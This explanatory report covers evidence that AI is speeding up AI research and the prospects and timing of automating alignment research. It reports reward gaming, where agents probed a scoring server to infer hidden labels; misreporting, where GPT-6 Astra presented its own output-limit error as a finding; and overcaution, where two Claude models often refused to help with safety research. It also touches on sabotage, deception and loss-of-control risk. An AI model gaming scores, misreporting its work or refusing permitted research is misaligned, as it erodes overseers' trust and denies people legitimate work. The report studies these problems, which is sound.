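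METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun in July 2026. In April, METR (2026) had noted that AI agents were credited with four recent records, which might suggest that agents were close to taking over the speedrun. In the July test, METR gave each of six models up to $10,000, including chip costs, to spend over five days, and started them from a record set in March. It compared their gains with the cost of human work, about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement.

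Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that held up when METR reran their solutions. Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 percent, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. METR calls the budget at which people catch up with an agent the agent's *expenditure horizon*. It ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the six models. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the two best models' ideas but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

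These amounts depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1 percent improvement cost people $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400. At $1,000, it would be only $120. METR's set-up was also wasteful, with experiments taking 70 to 90 percent of most runs' costs. But a cheaper set-up would probably not have raised the final speed much. The newest models were still finding improvements at budgets of several thousand dollars, but each doubling of the budget added only about as much as the one before.

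The apple-picking model also explains why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. The first run has already picked the low branches when the second begins. Two people do better, because each can still reach all the apples that are left. An agent looks most impressive on a problem that no other agent has worked on, because the low branches are still unpicked.

The next model may be able to do much more. METR (2026), in a note on measuring model ability, gives reasons to think that new models typically make possible some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect progress to come in jumps, with each generation of models quickly making the improvements it can and people then continuing at their old rate. If each jump improves the next generation enough, it can lead to another jump without human help. Whether this happens depends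 on how many improvements are just beyond the current model's ability.

An early success in safety research is ambiguous in the same way. If AI agents find ten flaws in a monitoring system in a week, those may be the only ten they are able to find. A funder can check by paying for a second week on the same system, then having a newer model and a human expert look for flaws the agents missed.

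## What AI systems have been shown to do in AI research

The NanoGPT speedrun is one small public problem. Outsiders can't learn how much AI adds to research on the largest models without data that companies normally keep secret. Anthropic showed METR some of that data for the 2026 assessment that estimated the company's pace of improvement had roughly doubled.

### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic

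METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

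Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Readers can follow the benchmark analysis but cannot check much of the rest.

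That analysis uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

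The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was and weaken the finding. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would not weaken the finding.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change in pace. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

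### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

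A new kind of model can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a straight-line trend from 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. But developers were already releasing reasoning models during much of METR's comparison period, so these models don't easily explain a change that began in October 2025.

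METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters to a funder who hopes for a growth spurt followed by years of cheap AI labour, but it is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Outside forecasters had expected a smaller speedup, and Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

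### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

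In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The evidence behind these reports has improved during the year. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

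### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent. The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer, mentioned earlier, comes from the same article.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without accounting for their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have paid for before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened, so it was probably worth less to the company than four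 years of an engineer's time. In a survey, METR (2026) likewise asked AI users separately how much faster they finish their tasks and how much more valuable their output is.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if, in exchange, its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. Redwood considers this very unlikely.

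### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa tries to work out this kind of uplift from the amount of code. Let C be the factor by which code output rose, s the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U the uplift. If the elasticity between coding and other work is 1, and AI helps only with code, then

U = C^s

With C = 8 and Kwa's assumption that coding took half of researchers' time, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

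That elasticity might not be 1, so Kwa also tries other values. Write ε for it, to keep it apart from τ and σ, and g for the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then

U = [s·g^(ε−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(ε−1))

C = g^ε / U^(ε−1)

Nobody outside the company can observe g, but the second equation makes it possible to infer g from the eightfold rise in code.

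| Elasticity, ε | Speedup per hour of coding, g | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift is about 2.5 to 3 whether coding and other work are strong complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, faster coding frees a third to nearly half of researchers' total time for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend almost all their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to reach that uplift.

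This stability is partly luck. Near ε = 1, a change in the elasticity changes the logarithm of U by about

s(1 − s) · [(ln C)²/2 − ln C] · (ε − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when C is e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure. If code output rose 100-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.8 at ε = 0.5 and 26 at ε = 2. The method will therefore become less useful if code output keeps growing, because the result will depend more on ε.

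Kwa also considers that AI may help less with code where mistakes have serious consequences than with routine code. Uplift would then be between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa settles on about 2.5. These figures exclude any help with work other than coding. If AI made that other work even 1.3 times as productive, the uplift of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

### Objections to the estimate

A METR trial in early 2025 gave a rough figure of 1.83 times as many lines of code for the same job when AI writes it. If that is right, Kwa's estimate of the uplift drops to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the rise in code per person, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then reached 5.8 times the old level in early 2026 and eight times in the next quarter.

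A more serious problem is that much of the code may have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project. One colleague suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very low value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of only about 1.6. The late rise in output does not resolve this problem, because people have more reason to write low-value code as coding takes less effort.

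Researchers may also not divide their time in the most productive way. Some may write more code because they enjoy working with AI or because managers notice it. One reader of Kwa's argument thought much of the new code at Anthropic probably went into products such as its coding agent. Such code can earn money without advancing research.

People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In February, METR (2026) found that developers in a newer trial were leaving out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and that the trial was probably missing the heaviest AI users, so its estimate of the speedup is probably too low.

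### What a doubled pace would require

METR's assessment gives another way to estimate uplift, starting from the results of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. (Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment.)

Models improve because researchers find better algorithms and because companies train them with more compute. If each used to supply half the growth in capability, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast while training compute grows as before. Cotra assumes that AI has made algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, which allows for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it. Researchers also need experiments, and AI does not increase the supply of those. If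 thinking and experiments have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, the speedup in thinking must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers still grows at the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. For this reason, Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff report informally.

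Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 differ partly because they are estimates for different dates. Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's staff had stronger internal models by October. But Cotra's figure also depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.7, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take a 26-fold increase in thinking instead of a ninefold one. At σ = ½ with equal weights, no increase in thinking, however large, could quite double it. If METR is right about AI's role, the very low estimates of σ from company spending are therefore hard to believe, at least for the kind of research Anthropic does. Alternatively, METR may have overestimated either the acceleration or AI's share of it.

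Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Anthropic meets it if capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that it already has.

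### Work that models still do badly

Faster progress at a company full of skilled people doesn't mean AI could do the research without them. Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing charts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the models against the standards employees have to meet. A score of 100 percent on a task would mean Epoch could hand it over to AI. In October, the two best models averaged 65 percent.

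The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities, and someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

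In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

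An average of 82 percent does not mean that AI saves 82 percent of the labour, because the models may have met the easier requirements and an employee still has to find and correct each flaw. Running more copies helps little if the models can't identify which copy did the best work.

The same weakness is a reason for caution about some of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. Automatic tests can also overstate success. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of real software would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

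Epoch has also built a test of whether AI can automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot yet do so.

Counting discoveries avoids some of the problems with counting code, since wordy or useless code can't inflate the count. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for a change in pace since language models came into use. But a count of discoveries can rise because people have started looking in places where AI makes the search easy, and it may give a minor software flaw the same weight as a major new algorithm. Public records also leave out the algorithms that AI companies keep secret, which matter most for the pace of AI research.

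### Which research tasks AI can take over

AI has come closest to replacing people at tasks with a fixed goal and a quick way to score the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

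How well models decide what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic selected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Because people had chosen badly at all of these moments, a score of 50 percent does not mean that the model's judgement equals a person's, and only the change in scores over time is informative.

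The table shows how quickly the results have moved. The first four rows come from Anthropic's article and the last from Epoch's two tests.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task a model can complete | 4 minutes (March 2024) | 12 hours (about two years later) |
| Speeding up training code | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |
| Open-ended coding sessions that succeed | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
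| Next step better than a researcher's poor choice | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Best average on Epoch's own work | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |

Anthropic says that people are still better than AI at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It argues that this need not slow progress much, since most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again. In contrast, one software developer said that AI agents let their team test many more product ideas, but that the team still found good ones about as often as before.

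Kwa's formula shows what different uplifts would imply, though none of this gives a direct value for τ. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and ε is below 1, faster coding alone can multiply their output by at most 2^(1/(1−ε)), even if coding takes no time. That limit is 4 at ε = 0.5, so Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is compatible with coding and the rest of the work being strong complements. A tenfold uplift would need an ε of at least 0.70, unless AI also helps with the rest of the work, which it probably does, given the results on planning and running experiments. The larger uplift estimates are therefore better evidence that AI can do a growing share of the tasks than that τ is high.

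If coding was half of research work and AI did 80 percent of it in May 2026, AI was doing roughly 40 percent of all the work. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how quickly AI takes over what remains, the share would have grown to between 65 and 85 percent by early December. That range is above the flip point found earlier for a hundredfold fall in price at τ = 0.61, which was about 62 percent of the tasks, and it includes the one at τ = ½, which was about 74 percent. Epoch's results support the lower end of the range, because even the best model in November left something in every task for a person to fix.

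## How much of safety research AI can take over

Those estimates are about AI research in general. AI may be able to do a larger or smaller share of safety research, depending on the kind of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides work on *alignment* (making AI systems act as their developers intend) into three kinds. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given some idea of what counts as aligned. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular AI system safer, for instance by checking the data it will train on.

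### What each kind requires

Automating empirical research requires agents that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results. AI companies want the same abilities for capability research, so Cotton-Barratt sees little need for anyone else to speed up the development of these agents. They could test a huge number of training methods against a given safety score. If an agent subtly distorted its results, someone could rerun the experiment, which limits the harm. But a rerun would not show that the agent had chosen an uninformative experiment.

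Someone also has to design the safety score, which Cotton-Barratt counts as conceptual research, although today the researchers who try to improve the score usually design it too and often find that the hardest part. Conceptual research is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress to train an AI on. Automating it would also help the most. An AI that did it well could prepare the automation of the other two kinds of research and judge how far to trust the results, so Cotton-Barratt thinks the alignment problem would then be nearly solved.

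A subtly untrustworthy AI could do a lot of damage in safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a flaw in a measure designed by AI would carry over into all later research that tries to improve it.

Direct work needs access to a system while its developer is training it. AI can already audit training tasks, watch for bad behaviour during training and grade a model's answers. Most ambitiously, a model that already cares about being aligned would help steer its own training. Direct work could make a system safe before anyone has settled the theory. But it would be hard to know whether the starting model was good enough, and methods that worked on one generation might fail on the next. An untrustworthy AI could also put its errors directly into a model that people will use, perhaps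 as the next AI researcher. Outside donors can fund little of this work because developers control the training.

### Trials on problems with a score

Anthropic has published two trials of AI doing empirical research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small model labels data, making many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. The score is 0 if the larger model does no better than the small one and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

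Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000, including chips. The human work would have cost a similar amount, $16,800, if both people worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's later trial paid its human researchers.

Checking the results was harder than it looked because the agents found tricks that none of the researchers had predicted. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a separate server for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out the correct label by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score changed. On a maths version of the task, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher.

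The results only partly carried over to other settings. The best method also worked on maths and coding data, while a second method worked on maths but not on coding. When the team tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

The second trial covered ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each failure to five Claude Opus 4.8 agents for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods for small open models. A separate program scored each method on several safety tests and rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

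The best method for each of the ten failures closed between 26 percent (flattery) and 96 percent (exploiting flaws in a goal) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. In all ten cases, that method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Improving a score on only one test did not produce gains that generalised.

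Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents still cost much less. Each uses about $4 of inference an hour, so a full run of five costs at most $960, excluding the training chips, while one untested human idea could cost $1,200.

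Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to direct work. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 percent in the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

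The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and says the methods "largely" preserve general abilities. Neither version tests whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a company would need to know before relying on them.

### Trials on open questions

Agents have done much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about models that work with tables of data. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model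 use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading AI conference.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had reviewed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help. They started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When an AI reviewer criticised the design of a study, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

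Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software led to nearly all the same problems. Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Stronger models have also come out since. In a forecast of how long AI can work unaided, Africa expects in the middle case that by mid-2027 researchers will be able to hand over open-ended experimental work, but not a full cycle of research.

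A model must also do the work without refusing or sabotaging it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the research. Refusals are at least easy to notice, so a funder can switch to another model.

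### Checking as an input

In the April trial, the agents' ideas were still simple enough that Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking them than they would have spent inventing them. Checking does not get cheaper just because AI labour does, though. As an illustration, suppose the field has 50 experts who can each check 200 results a year, about one per working day. With M for the number of results AI produces in a year, E for the number of experts and c for the checks each one can do,

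checked results = the smaller of M and E × c

The cap is 10,000 results a year. Once AI produces that many, spending another dollar on AI labour adds no results, however cheap that labour has become, but an extra expert adds 200. The labour elasticity, τ, is zero at this step.

Checking also limits how far the price of a result can fall before the field reaches the cap. At the first section's $330,000 a year for a researcher, a one-day check costs $1,650. If producing a result costs $14,850 today, a checked result costs $16,500, and free AI labour would make it ten times cheaper at most. Kirgis and colleagues report that properly grading an open-ended paper took days. If a check takes three days, it costs $4,950, and the price of a checked result can fall only fourfold. The 50 experts can then check only about 3,300 results a year. The price would fall less if funders competing for the same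 experts drove up their pay.

Automatic tests can get around this cap. In the August trial, software scored 1,601 methods, and people spent their time building and validating the tests. An expert who spends half a year building such a test checks 100 fewer results but may get thousands of automatic ones in return. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. But nobody can build a test for a failure they haven't thought of, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous failures may be too new or rare to have a test.

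AI reviewers could also screen results before an expert sees them. If one result in ten is sound and the screen raises that to one in two without discarding good work, experts will find five times as many sound results in the same time. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints as the human graders, but mixed fatal ones with trivial ones. Both papers were bad, so the trial did not test whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

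A funder can also pay for more human checking. Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, pays its reviewers and gives them a bonus for early reviews.

### Errors that get past the checkers

Experts make mistakes too. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The next table shows how imperfect checking would affect the field's 10,000 checks, assuming that experts accept every sound result.

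| Share of AI results that are sound | Sound results accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong, if experts catch 90% of errors | If they catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% | 8% |
| 2% | 200 | 83% | 33% |

If AI produces mostly bad work, even careful experts will end up with research that nobody should rely on. Buying more of the same AI labour doesn't help, but using a model that gets more results right does.

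Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to catch than human errors, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Some are also unlike mistakes a person would make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would let the model being tested recognize the test. Reviewers may also hurry if they have many papers to check.

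More research may also add less evidence than it seems to. Suppose ten studies each test whether a new model is safe. A safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model has about a one in a thousand chance of passing all ten. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption and would pass any model. An unsafe model then has about a one in ten chance of passing them all, and adding ninety more studies that rely on the same assumption barely lowers that chance. Bowkis and colleagues think AI research will share assumptions more than human research does, because the agents are often copies of one model.

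*Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful. If AI lacks the judgement to choose good projects, people could let it try many things, keep the most interesting findings and have it replicate those findings many times. Replication would catch lucky results and coding errors, but agents that share an assumption could repeat the same mistake every time.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, since people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, and expects that research to help automate the rest. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual work, which people evaluate mostly by thinking about it. One commenter replied that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work, citing the very different published figures they had found for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters. If the commenter is right, even a project that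 looks purely experimental may need more expert time than its budget allows.

### Which research speeds up first

AI could make capability research much faster while safety research still depends on experts. One forecaster expects most areas of capability research to speed up tenfold before safety research does. The forecast scores five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores favouring automation, and combines the scores into a weighted average. Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. The scores are based partly on the forecaster's judgement and partly on that of AI models.

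Feedback makes the biggest difference between capability and safety research. Capability researchers can usually measure at once whether a change helped, and their areas average 7.5 on this factor, compared with 3.4 for safety areas. Capability research also relies more on engineering and less on new insight. Building software around models so that they can work as agents is the highest-rated area, at 7.35, and alignment theory is the lowest, at 4.04.

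Compute, by contrast, favors safety research, which needs less of it and so should benefit more from extra thinking. Safety areas average 8.1 on this factor, against 4.5 for capability areas. Compute and feedback have equal weights in the forecast. If compute had about 2.2 times its present weight, with the others unchanged, the two overall averages would be equal. The forecast therefore depends partly on σ, the experiment elasticity. If researchers can't easily replace experiments with thinking, the shortage of chips will hold back capability research more than safety research.

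The scores also overlap more than the averages suggest. Testing models for dangerous abilities scores 5.93 and finding ways to use untrusted AI safely scores 5.78, both above the 5.37 for improving the first stage of training. Anthropic's trials suggest that work on safety problems with a clear score can speed up early. The forecaster adds that one advance in AI could speed up every area at nearly the same time, and that the model ignores human bottlenecks and the effects of partial automation. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how heavily progress on leading models depends on open-ended research. If it depends heavily on such research, the weaknesses they found would slow capability research too.

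I would expect the order in the forecast to hold for conceptual work but not for all empirical work.

 

Empirical alignment research needs nearly the same abilities as capability research, so AI should become useful for both at about the same time. Even in empirical work, though, Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may later improve more slowly than capabilities. They trained small models for 30 minutes at a time, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and experiments on those failures would take much longer. Carlsmith, replying to a comment, also thought it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate.

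### Safety money that arrives late

If AI speeds up capability research before safety research, a funder who saves may find that safety research gets cheaper only after AI systems have become much more capable. The forecaster gives the example of a world in which capability research becomes ten times faster in 2030, but safety research does not until 2032. In those two years, capabilities would advance as much as in twenty years at the old pace. Safety researchers would then have cheap AI labour but a much harder problem, and companies might already have deployed the new systems.

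A shorter delay could also leave too little time for some projects. If the takeoff period lasts 18 months and AI becomes useful for safety research a year after it starts, a saver has six months left. The project described earlier, with twelve rounds of month-long training runs, would no longer fit.

Spending early has a similar weakness, since methods developed on today's models may not work on later ones. For example, the idea that brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 had done well on a model small enough to train in under two hours. Early money is safer in work that doesn't depend on a particular model, such as training people to check results.

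The first section's rule shows how much lateness a saver can accept for each kind of work. With the same 20 percent return on savings, and ignoring the losses from doing the work in a rush, waiting is better if the chance of being too late is below

1 − 1/(1.2 × k)

where k is the number of times more research a dollar will buy later. For experiments with an automatic score, k might be 10, and waiting is better unless the chance of being too late exceeds 92 percent. If expert checking holds k to 2, the limit is 58 percent. For conceptual work that AI can't yet do, k may be close to 1, and a 17 percent chance of being too late is enough to make spending now the better choice.

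## How an AI company should spread safety compute over the takeoff period

An AI company can't save unused chip time for later, so it has to decide each month how much of its compute to use for safety research. Gan works out the best schedule for a regulator who makes that decision and wants to minimise the chance that people irreversibly lose control over AI.

### Capability, knowledge and danger

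Write x, s and i for the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers. Total compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. It rises at this rate:

change in F = research productivity × √(x·K)

Research productivity depends on the model doing the research and rises tenfold over the period. Progress scales with the square root of the capability share, so halving that share slows progress by only 29 percent. If the company keeps the starting shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent, which Gan calls full speed, the period lasts 18 months.

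Safety knowledge, S, grows according to

change in S = safety productivity × y(s)

y(s) = ½ + ½·√(s/0.05)

*Safety productivity* is the knowledge that a month of safety work adds when safety has 5 percent of compute. The learning function, y(s), adjusts this for other shares of compute. Half of the learning at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by watching its released models. The other half grows with the square root of the share. Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore raises learning by about a fifth, and devoting all compute to safety multiplies it by 2.7.

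The *hazard* is the chance per month of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × change in F] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, which builds up every month. k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how far capability rises, not on how long that takes. Slower progress therefore increases the danger from models in use but doesn't change the danger from training. Safety knowledge reduces both. If the company spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, it learns enough to halve the hazard every eight months. H is the total hazard over the period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

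The starting risks are assumed rather than estimated. The AI Futures Project gave a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and a 40 percent chance under careful regulation, "for the sake of example". Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and picks the value for safety productivity that would produce it. Gan also runs the model with a full-speed risk of 25 percent.

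The risk depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If its productivity is half the assumed value and the models are just as dangerous, the risk at full speed is 94 percent, and nearly tripling the share of compute spent on safety only reduces it to 88 percent.

### What front-loading achieves

In the main comparison, the extra safety compute can reduce the value of the services customers receive during the period by up to 11.5 percent, or about two months' worth.

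| Plan | Safety share of compute | Risk if 75% at full speed | Risk if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Twelve steps | Over a third, falling to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |

The twelve-step plan roughly halves H, whichever starting risk is right. A little over a fifth of that reduction comes from timing, since the constant share, which costs customers just as much, achieves the rest.

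The early stage of the two-stage plan lasts for most of the takeoff period. The company switches to the second stage when capability reaches 0.3, which happens around month 12 because capability rises slowly at first. By then, the company has built up enough knowledge to make the hazard 25 percent lower than under the constant share. Over the whole period, the two-stage plan uses about 5 percent less chip time on safety than the constant share.

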